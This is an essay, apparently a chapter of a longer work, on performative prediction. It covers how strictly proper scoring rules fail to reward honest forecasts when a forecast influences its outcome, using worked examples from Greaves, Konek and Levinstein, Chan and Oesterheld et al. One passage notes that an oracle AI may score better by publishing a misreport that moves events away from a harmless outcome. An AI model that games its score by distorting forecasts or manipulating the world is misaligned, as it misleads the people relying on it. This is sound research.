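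In *Promotion*, Alice has an insecure boss who is more likely to promote her if she seems to lack confidence. She is hopeless at play-acting, so she seems unconfident only if she is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Her expected Brier loss is

(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x·x² = (1 − x)³ + x³ = 1 − 3x + 3x²

The slope, 6x − 3, is zero at x = 0.5, where the loss is at its lowest, 0.25. A credence of 0.5 is also the only fixed point. Alice's best score therefore comes with the most uncertain outcome possible. The two parts of the loss explain why:

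outcome uncertainty = 0.25 − (x − 0.5)²

forecast error = 4(x − 0.5)²

As her credence moves away from 0.5, the outcome becomes more predictable, but the forecast error grows four times as fast as the uncertainty shrinks. At a credence of 0.2, she has a 0.8 chance of promotion. The uncertainty falls to 0.16, but the error rises to 0.36, so the total is 0.52, more than twice her loss at 0.5.

Alice is constrained because she can't fake her mood. If she could look dejected in front of her boss while privately recording whatever she liked, she would look as dejected as possible, make the promotion certain, and record a probability of 1. For forecasters less constrained than Alice, a deliberately somewhat inaccurate report can score best.

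*The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) works through both cases and adds an all-or-nothing version of Promotion, in which the boss is certain to promote Alice if her credence is below one half and certain not to otherwise. No credence is accurate, as in the epidemic where the government reacts to the forecast. But outcome uncertainty is zero whatever she thinks, so an outsider who knew her credence could predict the result perfectly.

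| Case | Chance of "yes" at credence x | Accurate credences | Best expected Brier score | Outcome uncertainty there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | x | all | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Promotion | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All-or-nothing Promotion | 1 if x < 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, Alice's best credence is exactly one half. The event then certainly doesn't happen, and she loses 0.25. At any higher credence the event would still certainly not happen, and at any lower one it would certainly happen, so in both cases she would lose more than 0.25.

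### Whether accuracy gained by changing the world makes a better belief

Bob scores better at a credence of 1 than at 0.5. Philosophers asked whether his belief is also better because many of them had come to rely on scoring rules in accuracy-first epistemology. On this view, accuracy is what fundamentally makes credences good, and the rules of rational belief have authority because following them is a good way to be accurate. Its defenders measure accuracy with strictly proper rules such as Brier's and take the rest of their methods from practical decision theory.

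Early accuracy-first arguments borrowed the assumption that a proposition's chance of being true does not depend on one's credence in it, which is McCarthy's assumption applied to belief. Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice likewise applies only if the state of the world does not depend on the act. Konek and Levinstein use a dinner example to show what goes wrong without this condition. Leaving the oven off saves gas whether you end up eating heartily or going hungry, so it seems better in either case. The reasoning fails because you will not eat unless you turn the oven on.

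Greaves dropped the assumption and asked what an accuracy-maximiser ought to believe. In Leap, she took the extreme credences to be the rational ones because only they are sure to match the truth exactly. Her most troublesome case is *Imps*. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and if her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of them will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2. If Emily is certain of the child she sees, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, and her total expected Brier loss is 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she gives the visible child a probability of zero, she loses 1 on that proposition, but all ten children are certain to come out and she can predict this perfectly, so her total loss is 1.

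Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. Emily accepts one large forecast error to make ten other events predictable. Under the Brier score, this lowers her total expected loss whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse. Under the log score, she would not lower her credence in the child she can see all the way to zero, because a credence of zero in something true has infinite loss. But a credence of about 0.06 has a total expected loss of about 4.2, against 6.9 for a credence of 1.

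Greaves thought it plainly irrational to disbelieve in a child who is standing right there. Since any reasonable accuracy measure adds up gains and losses across propositions, she concluded that accuracy-first epistemology cannot capture the ordinary notion of rational belief. No version of the theory she examined agreed with intuition in every case. Her argument is strong against anyone who counts accuracy however it arises, but it is a weaker guide to what should replace that view, because it relies on conflicting intuitions. She accepts Bob gaining accuracy in Leap by changing his chance of success, but not Emily gaining it in Imps by changing what the children do, and she gives no general reason for the difference.

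Konek and Levinstein argue that neither making the outcome predictable nor making the forecast come true is an acceptable reason for belief. They use an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a man who is shopping from a list and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list and comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes down butter when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit, so an action is good if it makes the world match them. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, so a belief is good if it matches the world. A detective who wrote "butter" and then swapped the margarine in the man's basket for butter would have an accurate record but would have done her job badly.

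They therefore evaluate a credence in two ways. To evaluate the *act* of adopting a credence, one asks what would happen if one adopted it, including how the chances would change. To evaluate the *state* of having it, one holds the chances fixed and asks which credence fits them best. When Bob's credence in a successful jump is 0.6, his chance of success is also 0.6. Given that chance, a credence of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, while a credence of 1 has an expected loss of 0.4. So 0.6 is the best state, but becoming certain is a better act, because it would raise his chance of success to 1 and reduce the expected loss to zero.

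The evaluation of states is the calculation behind strict properness. Konek and Levinstein hold that rational belief depends only on this calculation, and that someone is irrational if she prefers, or should prefer, another state to her own. On this view, Bob is rational at any credence, Alice only at 0.5, and Emily only if she believes in the child she can see. They regard choosing a credence for its effects as a practical decision, like building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary to learn more. Someone who respects her sister's privacy gives up some accuracy, but her beliefs are not irrational.

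They consider the objection that rational people would then pass up accuracy they could have had, and reply with an analogy to choosing a birthday present. You can be sure that your partner gets what she wants by buying her socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks. Choosing a present based on what she already wants will probably match her desires less well, but it is still the better method, because it fits the present to the desire rather than the desire to the present.

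Others might object that the theory gives little guidance. If Alice's credence is 0.2, her chance is 0.8, so she should prefer a credence of 0.8. But if she moved there, her chance would become 0.2, and she should prefer her old credence. Konek and Levinstein accept that their theory identifies bad states to be in but not which states to move to, though they add that one can loosely call an act rational if it leads to a state its holder would not want to leave. In the all-or-nothing Promotion no such state exists, and Alice is irrational whatever she believes. They compare her with Betsy, who must push one of two buttons wired to sense her preferences, so that whichever one she prefers pays her less. They think the fault lies with the world in both cases.

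The greater difficulty is explaining why Emily is irrational once she has taken the bribe. She is then certain that there is no child in front of her and that ten children will come out, so she expects her credences to be perfectly accurate and has no reason to prefer others. To show that she is irrational, Konek and Levinstein need the further principle that she should estimate a state's accuracy from the chances she knows and not from her own credences. They concede in a footnote that this principle is not fully general, because it would give the wrong answer in a version of Imps where the bribe is for false credences about the chances themselves.

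James Joyce's 1998 argument that incoherent credences are always less accurate than some coherent alternative is one of the founding arguments of the accuracy programme. In his 2018 chapter *Accuracy, Ratification, and the Scope of Epistemic Consequentialism*, he answers the bribe objection by denying that the programme is consequentialist in the way the objection requires. On this view, accuracy is the standard for assessing credences, but it is not a quantity that believers should try to produce. "Ratification" comes from decision theory, where an option is ratifiable if you would still judge it best supposing you had decided on it. If we apply that test to credences, Alice can ratify only 0.5, and Emily cannot ratify disbelief if she takes her evidence into account.

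But Bob can ratify every credence, so the test does not help him choose one. The denial also weakens the appeal of the accuracy programme, which was attractive partly because it explained the rules of rational belief as a means to something worth having. The more sharply one separates assessing accuracy from pursuing it, the less of that explanation survives. *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, a review of the volume in which the chapter appears, notes that Joyce sees a need for categorical distinctions of this sort, and complains that the field's technical achievements have sometimes obscured the philosophical issues.

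Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* is mainly about a conflict between conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, and maximising expected accuracy. In her example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt can stop you from doing a handstand, so your chance of managing it equals your credence that you will. Suppose that before the teacher told you this, your credence in success conditional on this information was 0.5. Conditionalisation requires you to adopt 0.5, but if you maximise expected accuracy in the ordinary sense of decision theory, you should adopt 0 or 1. Earlier authors had proved that conditionalisation always maximises expected accuracy, so Carr asks what quantity they had calculated.

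They had kept the probabilities constant while varying the credence. When your credence and the chance are both 0.5, this method gives being certain an expected Brier loss of 0.5. But if you became certain, the chance would become 1, so you would expect a loss of zero. Carr argues that 0.5 is not the expected accuracy of either the act of becoming certain or the state of being certain, and that epistemologists have yet to explain what it measures.

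Carr concludes that epistemic utility theorists face a choice. If they count the effects of credences, they keep the idea that belief aims at truth, but lose conditionalisation and even probabilistic coherence. If they ignore the effects, they keep those rules but can no longer explain why anyone should follow them. Carr prefers to keep the rules, and rejects Greaves's verdict that only extreme credences are rational in cases like Leap. Her position has a weakness that she acknowledges, which is that the calculation that ignores the effects is "so much uninterpreted formalism" until someone justifies it.

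Konek and Levinstein offer the direction of fit as that justification, and the birthday present is partly an answer to her. The comparison is persuasive because everyone already has a reason to respect what a partner wants before she has taken the pill. It gives no such reason to someone who doubts that accuracy is worth less when the believer has brought it about, and who may suspect that "direction of fit" only restates the conclusion. *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a rival norm on behalf of such doubters. It opposes what it calls actualist norms, such as believing whatever is in fact likely given your evidence, and relates its own norm to the idea that you may assert what would be likely enough to be true if you asserted it. Defenders of this norm still have to answer the objection from epistemic bribes.

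A principal who pays for forecasts cannot solve this problem by adopting Konek and Levinstein's view. Konek and Levinstein accept that if Emily cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is the act that gets her what she wants, and a forecaster who cares only about her score is in the same position. Direction of fit gives us grounds to criticise her as a believer, but it does not change her payment, because a scoring rule depends only on the forecast and the outcome, not on which one she adjusted to fit the other.

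## How a forecaster trades honesty for predictability

The employee with the Friday deadline could make the outcome certain by leaving out a crucial part, and she could still forecast it accurately because she was free to report any probability. A forecaster who can influence the outcome only through her forecast has to change her report to change the outcome. A report she picks for its effect on readers will usually not match the resulting probability, so she makes the event more predictable but her forecast less accurate.

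### An example with partial influence

Suppose that an event has a 0.7 chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that a published forecast moves the chance 30 per cent of the way from 0.7 towards the published number. The response function is

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7) = 0.49 + 0.3p

Its only fixed point is 0.7. If a forecaster publishes 0.7, the chance stays at 0.7, so the forecast is exactly right and has an expected Brier loss of 0.21.

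She can do better. The expected loss of a report p, when the chance is q, is q − 2pq + p². Here q is not a constant, so we replace it with 0.49 + 0.3p:

expected loss = (0.49 + 0.3p)(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.49 − 0.68p + 0.4p²

The slope of her expected loss, −0.68 + 0.8p, is zero at p = 0.85. If she publishes 0.85, the chance of the event rises to 0.745 and her expected loss falls to 0.201.

| Report | Resulting chance | Outcome uncertainty | Forecast error | Expected Brier loss |
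|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| 0.80 | 0.730 | 0.1971 | 0.0049 | 0.2020 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.1900 | 0.0110 | 0.2010 |
| 0.90 | 0.760 | 0.1824 | 0.0196 | 0.2020 |
| 1.00 | 0.790 | 0.1659 | 0.0441 | 0.2100 |

Overstating the chance by 0.15 removes 0.020 of outcome uncertainty and adds 0.011 of forecast error. In the last row, a forecaster who announces that an event with a 79% chance is certain expects the same score as an honest forecaster.

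A small exaggeration improves her expected score in this example because the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration, while the penalty grows with its square. If she overstates by a small amount d, the chance rises by 0.3d and the outcome uncertainty falls by about 0.12d. The penalty for forecast error is (0.7d)², or 0.49d². For d = 0.01, the benefit is about 25 times the penalty.

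*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post from which the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues grew, compares the forecaster to a trader who can move the market. Under the Brier score, raising a report by 0.01 amounts to buying 0.02 of a ticket that pays 1 if the answer is yes, at a price equal to the report. A report of 0.5 scores the same either way, so a forecaster who reports 0.7 holds 0.4 of a ticket. If the chance of "yes" is also 0.7, the next 0.02 is fairly priced, but buying it raises that chance by 0.003, which adds 0.0012 to the value of what she already holds. So she keeps buying, even as the price rises further above what the tickets are worth. At 0.85, the tickets are worth only 0.745, so buying another 0.02 would lose her 0.0021. It would also add 0.003 × 0.7 = 0.0021 to the value of the 0.7 of a ticket she already holds, so she stops there.

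A reader of the post suggested that this might explain why people are overconfident. If confidence makes success more likely, as it did for Bob at the chasm, the belief that scores best is more extreme than the truth. This conjecture assumes that something like a scoring rule shapes what people believe.

Machine-learning researchers describe the same gap in other terms. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a coin whose bias depends partly on the probability that a model assigns to it. With the numbers set to match the example above, the paper's formulas give forecasts of 0.85 and 0.70. They call the model that forecasts 0.85 performatively optimal, because it has the lowest loss when its effect on the coin is included. The model that forecasts 0.70 is performatively stable, meaning that no other model would do better on the data that this one brings about.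 In this example, the two models coincide only when the forecast has no influence on the coin.

Perdomo and colleagues treat low loss as the goal, so they would count 0.85 as the better forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues treat honesty as the goal. They show that under a strictly proper rule the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, and they regard the incentive to report anything else as a defect. Which goal is better depends largely on who uses the forecast. Someone deciding how much insurance to buy against the event wants to know its actual chance, so the published 0.85 misleads her when that chance is 0.745. The stable forecast of 0.70 would have been accurate.

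### Drift and reversion

Readers may also react in the opposite direction. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models both reactions. In the drift model, the chance moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the example. This covers cases like inflation, where a forecast of rising prices leads people to buy early, which pushes prices up. In the reversion model, a confident forecast makes the event less certain. If pollsters announce that a candidate will almost certainly win, some of her supporters stay at home and the result is closer.

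Under drift and the Brier score, Chan solves for the best report exactly. If the event's chance without a forecast is s, and the forecast moves it a share α of the way, then

best report = s + α(2s − 1)/(2 − 4α)

as long as α is below one half and the result lies between 0 and 1. With s = 0.7 and α = 0.3 this gives 0.85. When s is above 0.5 the forecaster overstates, and when it is below she understates, so she always exaggerates towards the nearer certainty.

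For reversion, Chan assumes that a forecast p moves the chance towards 0.5 by the share 4(p − 0.5)². A forecast of 0.5 has no effect, and a forecast of 0 or 1 turns the event into a coin toss. If the chance without a forecast is 0.7, the response function is

f(p) = 0.7 − 0.8(p − 0.5)²

A forecast of 0.7 is accurate before publication, but publishing it lowers the chance to 0.668. The forecast that stays accurate once published is about 0.675, and the best-scoring forecast is lower still.

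| Report | Resulting chance | Outcome uncertainty | Forecast error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.2100 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.2167 | 0.0012 | 0.2179 |
| 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.2192 | 0 | 0.2192 |
| 0.700 | 0.668 | 0.2218 | 0.0010 | 0.2228 |

Under reversion, the forecaster makes her forecast less accurate in order to make the event more predictable. When she lowers her report from 0.675 to 0.648, the chance rises from 0.675 to 0.683, so her report understates how predictable the event is. This adds 0.0012 in forecast error but lowers uncertainty by 0.0025. A forecaster who only wanted her forecast to come true would have stayed at 0.675, where the forecast and the chance agree. The two motives are easier to confuse under drift, because there the forecaster pulls the chance towards her forecast.

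Chan also computed the best reports numerically under the Brier score, the log score and the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. Under all three, the forecaster did best by shifting the report away from 0.5 under drift and toward 0.5 under reversion. Under reversion, the Brier and spherical scores kept the forecaster's report closer to the chance without a forecast than the log score did. Under drift, none of the three was best throughout. Someone who does not know how readers will react therefore has no good basis for choosing among them.

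### Fining the forecaster for misreporting

An organisation that pays for forecasts might check them. Chan supposes that an auditor may discover a misreport, that discovery is more likely the further the forecast is from s, and that a forecaster who is caught pays a fine. In his worked case the expected fine is (k/2)(p − s)², where k combines the size of the fine with the chance of getting caught, and the denominator in the formula for drift becomes 2 − 4α + k. In the 0.85 example, the best report falls to 0.743 when k = 2 and to 0.706 when k = 20.

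No fine brings the report all the way to 0.7. Chan proves this for both models and for every strictly proper rule, whenever s is not 0, 0.5 or 1. Under drift, a tiny misreport is still worthwhile because its expected fine is proportional to its square, while its benefit is proportional to the misreport itself. A large fine makes the remaining distortion very small, so the proof matters less in practice than it may seem to.

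The more serious problem is that the auditor checks reports against s, the chance the event would have had without a forecast, and Chan counts any other report as manipulation. Under drift, s is also the fixed point, so the definition is harmless. Under reversion, the accurate report is 0.675, and a forecaster who gives it risks a fine for not saying 0.7. With the figures above, k = 4 happens to make her report exactly accurate, but a heavier fine pushes her towards 0.7, which overstates the resulting chance by 0.032. Chan concedes that the definition of manipulation needs more work, since a forecaster may change the chance whatever she reports.

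Chan's remedy is to pay the forecaster a flat fee and rely on the audit alone to keep her honest. The fee gives her no stake in the outcome, so her report affects only the expected fine, and she reports s. This may suit a salaried economist whose employer can read her working papers. But it requires an auditor who can judge how far the report is from s, and anyone who could do that reliably would have little need of the forecaster. Chan adds that he does not know how to fine an algorithm, or how the scheme would encourage a forecaster to find out what s is.

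### The result for every strictly proper rule

Chan's results cover two particular response functions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any report that gives every outcome some probability, there is a response function for which that report is the only fixed point, yet some other report scores higher.

The proof starts from a case like Bob's jump in Leap, where every report is accurate. Because the curve of honest scores is strictly convex, some reports score higher than the one chosen as the fixed point. The proof then weakens the forecast's effect slightly, so that the chance ends up a little closer to the fixed point than the report is. Only the fixed point is still accurate, but if the change is small enough, the reports that scored higher still do. For example, if the fixed point is 0.7 and the chance moves 90 per cent of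 the way from there to the forecast, reporting 1 makes the chance 0.97. The expected Brier loss is then 0.03, against 0.21 for the accurate report of 0.7.

No scoring rule therefore makes honesty the best policy for every response function. When the forecast has no effect on the outcome, only strictly proper rules always make honesty best, and for each of those rules the proof gives a response function under which it is not. Boeken and colleagues later found that the classical rules can fail even after the question is changed to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

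The result also means that asking an oracle AI only questions with a single, harmless fixed point may not prevent harm. The forecaster may still score better by publishing a prediction other than the fixed point, which would move the event away from the harmless outcome distribution.

One contrived response function would not show that the problem is common, so Oesterheld and colleagues also ask how often the best report is a fixed point. For a yes/no event the answer comes from setting the slope of the expected score to zero. Under the Brier score the condition is

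p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5)

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function, that is, how much the chance moves per unit change in the forecast. In the first example the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is the gap between 0.85 and 0.745. Under any other smooth rule, a different function of p takes the place of p − 0.5.

The left-hand side is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if it is exactly 0.5 or the forecast has no marginal influence there. For Alice, whose boss promotes people who lack confidence, the fixed point is 0.5, and her best credence is also the accurate one. But if her chance of promotion is 0.9(1 − x) instead of 1 − x, the accurate credence is 0.474, while the best-scoring one is 0.482, which gives her a 0.466 chance of promotion.

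Oesterheld and colleagues consider a smooth response function drawn at random from a distribution that gives no particular value or slope a positive probability. They prove that, for any number of outcomes, the probability is zero that the best report is a fixed point strictly inside the range.

The assumptions are mild for events that people react to, but they exclude the weather. A forecast of rain has a slope of exactly zero, which a random draw of this kind would never produce. The theorem also rules out only exact equality between the best report and the truth. A difference of one part in a million would satisfy it, so one needs to know how large the gap is.

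### How large the misreport can be

The condition for the best report also limits how far that report can be from the resulting chance. If the slope of the response function never exceeds L in size, the best report p under the Brier score is within L × |p − 0.5| of that chance, so at most L/2 away. Under the log score, Oesterheld and colleagues find a bound of about 0.22L. They also construct scoring rules for yes/no events that make the bound as small as one likes, though with very uneven stakes.

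When L is below 1, dividing the bound on the gap by 1 − L gives a bound on how far the report can be from the fixed point. This second bound is exact in the first example, where 0.105/0.7 is 0.15, the distance from 0.70 to 0.85. If that example uses the log score instead of the Brier score, the best report is about 0.795, the chance becomes 0.728, and the gap shrinks from 0.105 to 0.066.

Another advantage of the log score is that the forecaster never reports certainty unless her forecast makes the outcome certain, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite. Under the Brier score, she often reports certainty when the outcome is still uncertain. For example, if the fixed point is about 0.79 and the chance moves 30 per cent of the way from there to her forecast, her best forecast is 1, although the chance is then only 0.85. This gap of 0.15 is the largest that the bound allows.

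Weak influence makes little difference, while very strong influence makes a large difference that cannot be detected from the forecast's accuracy. The table shows the best report under the Brier score when the fixed point is 0.7.

| Share of the way the chance moves | Best report | Resulting chance | Gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.7025 | 0.0225 | 0.2095 |
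| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.105 | 0.201 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.030 |

With a share of 0.1, the best misreport improves the expected score by only 0.0005, which a forecaster could easily fail to notice. With a share of 0.9, she moves the chance from 0.7 to 0.97, and her forecast is off by 0.03. Her track record would look better than that of the forecaster in the third row, who moved the chance by only 0.045. The size of the forecast error is therefore a poor measure of how much a forecaster has changed the chance of the outcome.

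Oesterheld and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they computed the best reports for straight-line response functions with slopes from 0 to 1. For slopes up to about one half, the largest gap across all positions of the fixed point matched their bound. At steeper slopes the gap shrank, partly because reports cannot go past 0 or 1 and partly because the chance follows the forecast more closely.

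One experiment used random response functions for events with five possible outcomes. Each function was a five-by-five table, with one column for each outcome, and each column was drawn uniformly from all possible outcome distributions. A column gave the distribution that would follow if the forecaster put all her probability on that outcome. For any other forecast, the distribution was the average of the columns, weighted by the forecast probabilities. The search for the report with the highest expected Brier score finished within two minutes for 948 of the 1,000 tables.

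The distance between two distributions here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each outcome's probability. The mean distance between the best report and the resulting distribution was 0.100, about the distance produced by moving 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the cases were above 0.138. The mean distance between the best report and the fixed point was 0.152, with a median of 0.092.

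The strength of the influence explained only part of the variation in the forecast's inaccuracy, with a correlation of about 0.31. The fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes mattered somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.41. One would expect this from the yes/no case, where the incentive to exaggerate disappears at 0.5 and grows on either side.

The general bound was very loose with five outcomes. On average it exceeded the actual inaccuracy by 0.404, about four times the inaccuracy itself. A version that accounts for how far the report is from an even spread exceeded the actual inaccuracy by only 0.064, but one can calculate it only after seeing the report.

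### What toy response functions can show

A counterexample with a made-up response function is enough to show that strictly proper rules do not guarantee honest forecasts when the forecast can affect the outcome. The bounds apply more widely, to every differentiable response function whose slope stays below L. Using them requires a value for L, but Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the response function and the principal does not. The bounds also do not cover the epidemic in which the government acts once the forecast passes one half, because the response jumps at that point.

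The simulated average of 0.100 depends on drawing the columns uniformly, and there is no reason to think that the public's reactions to forecasts follow that distribution. Most single forecasts probably influence events much less than a random table does, but the post notes that influence could add up when a system answers thousands of related questions. It presents the simulations as a source of intuition about how large the effect could be, and says it is unclear how well the figures carry over to realistic settings.

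The models also assume that readers do not learn. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly require that the same model produce the same outcome distribution whenever anyone deploys it. But readers who notice that events forecast at 0.85 happen about three times in four will start to discount the forecasts, which changes the response function. The forecaster might then exaggerate more to get the same effect, or she might lose her influence altogether. We cannot determine which from a model that keeps the response function fixed.

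Real forecasters would be unsure of their influence, which would make them exaggerate less but would not make them honest. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that her forecast moves the chance 30 per cent of the way towards it and that it does nothing. If the response is linear, she can average the two and act as if the share were 15 per cent, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out in a footnote. Her best report is then 0.743. If she overestimates her influence and publishes 0.85 when the forecast does nothing, she loses 0.0225 compared with an honest report, which is two and a half times what she would have gained had she been right.

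### Choosing among several fixed points

When a yes/no event has several fixed points, the forecaster can influence the outcome and still be completely accurate. The earlier response function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. No strictly proper rule would lead her to choose 0.6, and the Brier score leaves her indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9.

The post also gives a test for which way the forecaster will move from an uncertain fixed point. If her score there would be higher for a yes than for a no, every higher fixed point gives her a higher expected score, and if it would be higher for a no, every lower one does. Under a symmetric rule, the fixed point farthest from 0.5 always has the highest expected score, and two that are equally far from 0.5 tie.

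An asymmetric rule can break the tie. The post proves that for either answer there is a strictly proper rule that rewards making that answer more likely. Its example for "yes" has the honest-score curve G(p) = p², which is the curve for the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 when the answer is yes. The bonus does not depend on her report, so honest reporting still maximizes her expected score when she has no influence on the answer. The three fixed points now score 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, and she picks 0.9. With the bonus on "no" instead, they score 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, and she picks 0.1. Even a bonus of 0.01 would break a tie between two accurate forecasts.

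The bonus that settled the tie between honest forecasts is too small once the forecaster may also misreport. With the same response function and the plain Brier score, her best report is 1, which makes the chance of "yes" 0.946 and her expected loss 0.054. Her best report at the other end is about 0.03, which makes the chance 0.082 and her expected loss 0.078. The tie disappears because the chance responds more strongly to the forecast near 0.9 than near 0.1, so exaggerating reduces her loss more near 0.9. A principal who wanted to avoid a "yes" would have to offer a bonus of about 0.03 on "no", roughly three times the bonus that settled the tie, to stop the forecaster from reporting that "yes" is certain.

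## Suppressing variance, simplifying the environment and learning more

So far the forecaster has mostly answered a single yes/no question and made the answer more predictable by moving its probability towards 0 or 1. Many forecasters instead predict quantities, such as next year's inflation, or answer a long series of questions. They have other ways to lower uncertainty, some of which leave every average and frequency unchanged.

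### Quantities

Suppose the manager of a bus route forecasts how long tomorrow's eight o'clock bus will take. Journey times follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and she reports that distribution honestly. For a quantity, the log score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred. If the journey takes y minutes,

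log score = −ln σ − ½ ln(2π) − (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The average of (y − μ)² is σ², so the last term averages ½ and

expected log score = −ln σ − 1.419

Halving σ therefore raises her expected log score by ln 2, or about 0.693, whether the standard deviation falls from ten minutes to five or from ten seconds to five. Each further halving adds the same amount. The log score cannot exceed zero when she assigns probabilities to a list of possible answers, but a density can exceed 1, so here the score has no upper limit.

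The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a common alternative for quantities, is based on distance instead. It is the one-dimensional case of the energy score, for which Boeken and colleagues give the formula. As a loss, it is the average distance between the result and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. If the forecast is honest, the result behaves like another draw, so the expected loss is half the average distance between two draws. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent draws has mean zero and standard deviation σ√2, so its average size is 2σ/√π. The expected loss is therefore σ/√π, or about 0.564σ, which cannot fall below zero.

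| Standard deviation (minutes) | Expected log score | Expected CRPS, as a score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.72 | −5.64 |
| 5 | −3.03 | −2.82 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | −0.06 |

Neither formula includes the mean. Suppose journeys take 40 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10, and the manager orders drivers to wait at stops so that journeys average 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 1. She gains 2.30 under the log score and 5.08 under the CRPS, but her passengers lose 20 minutes a day. She would gain as much by reducing the standard deviation to 1 while keeping the 40-minute average, which the passengers would welcome.

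The two rules differ in when she should stop. Under the CRPS, each minute she takes off the standard deviation gains 0.564, so she should stop once removing another minute takes more effort than that gain is worth. Under the log score, the gain per minute is 1/σ, which is 0.1 at a standard deviation of ten minutes and 1 at one minute, so her incentive to continue grows as the standard deviation shrinks. In practice, the precision of the company's records limits the total gain. If it records whole minutes, the possible answers form a list again and the best log score is zero.

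Under the log score, lower uncertainty does not always mean lower variance. Suppose another bus takes exactly 20 minutes on half of all days and exactly 60 on the other half. Its standard deviation is 20 minutes, twice that of the first bus. With times in whole minutes, an honest forecaster expects a log score of −0.69 for this bus and about −3.72 for the first one. Her expected CRPS is −10 for this bus and −5.64 for the first. The expected log score depends on how many travel times are plausible, while the expected CRPS also depends on how far apart they are.

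### What the forecaster knows

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, covers it, and asks a forecaster for the probability of heads. If the forecaster has not seen the coin, her honest report is 0.5 and her log score is −0.693. If she has looked, she reports 1 or 0 and her log score is 0. Over many tosses, the coin still lands heads half the time in both cases. The uncertainty that matters for scoring is therefore the uncertainty that remains given what the forecaster knows when she reports.

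The size of the gain has a general formula. Let Y be the outcome and X whatever the forecaster observes beforehand. After seeing x, an honest forecaster reports the probabilities P(y|x). Averaged over everything she might see, her expected log score is the sum of P(x,y) ln P(y|x) over all pairs of x and y. Without the observation she would report P(y), and her expected score would be the sum of P(x,y) ln P(y). The difference is

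gain = sum of P(x,y) ln [P(y|x)/P(y)]

This is the mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y). It is zero if the observation tells her nothing about the outcome, and it cannot exceed the entropy of Y, which she reaches only if the observation settles the answer. Hence

expected log score = −H(Y) + I(X;Y)

If a glimpse of the coin is right nine times in ten, she reports 0.9 for the side she thinks she saw. Her expected log score is then −0.325, which is 0.368 higher than without the glimpse. Her expected Brier score improves by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which is the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition.

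The forecaster can therefore raise her score by making the outcome less variable, which lowers H(Y), or by strengthening the connection between the outcome and what she knows, which raises I(X;Y). She can strengthen that connection by learning about the outcome or by making the outcome follow something she already knows.

| What she does | Frequency of heads | H(Y) | I(X;Y) | Expected log score |
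|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Looks at the coin | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Substitutes a two-headed coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns the coin to match her own secret random list | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

All three actions earn a perfect score. An auditor might detect the two-headed coin from the results, but only if she knows how often heads should come up, and nobody knows that rate for most real events. Looking at the coin and turning it to match a secret list produce identical records of forecasts and results. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene, for instance by letting the forecaster see the coin but not touch it.

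A secret list is plausible in practice. Suppose a regional manager forecasts which of ten shops will get this month's surprise inspection. If the choice is random and she has no information, her expected log score is −ln 10, or about −2.30. If she draws up the list herself, at random, she knows the answer and scores zero, the maximum, while the inspections remain just as unpredictable to the shopkeepers. Checking whether the world had become more regular would not detect this kind of influence.

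### Fewer, duller and easier questions

A forecaster who covers many events can raise her expected score by simplifying the environment. Suppose she forecasts which of 20 market stalls will open tomorrow, and each opens with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Her expected log score for the market as a whole is 20 × −0.693, or −13.9. She can bring it to zero by closing the market, or by having every trader sign a contract to open daily. She can also persuade the traders to follow one leader, so that either all of them open or none does. Each stall still opens on half of all days, but the market has only two possible states, and her expected score is −0.693.

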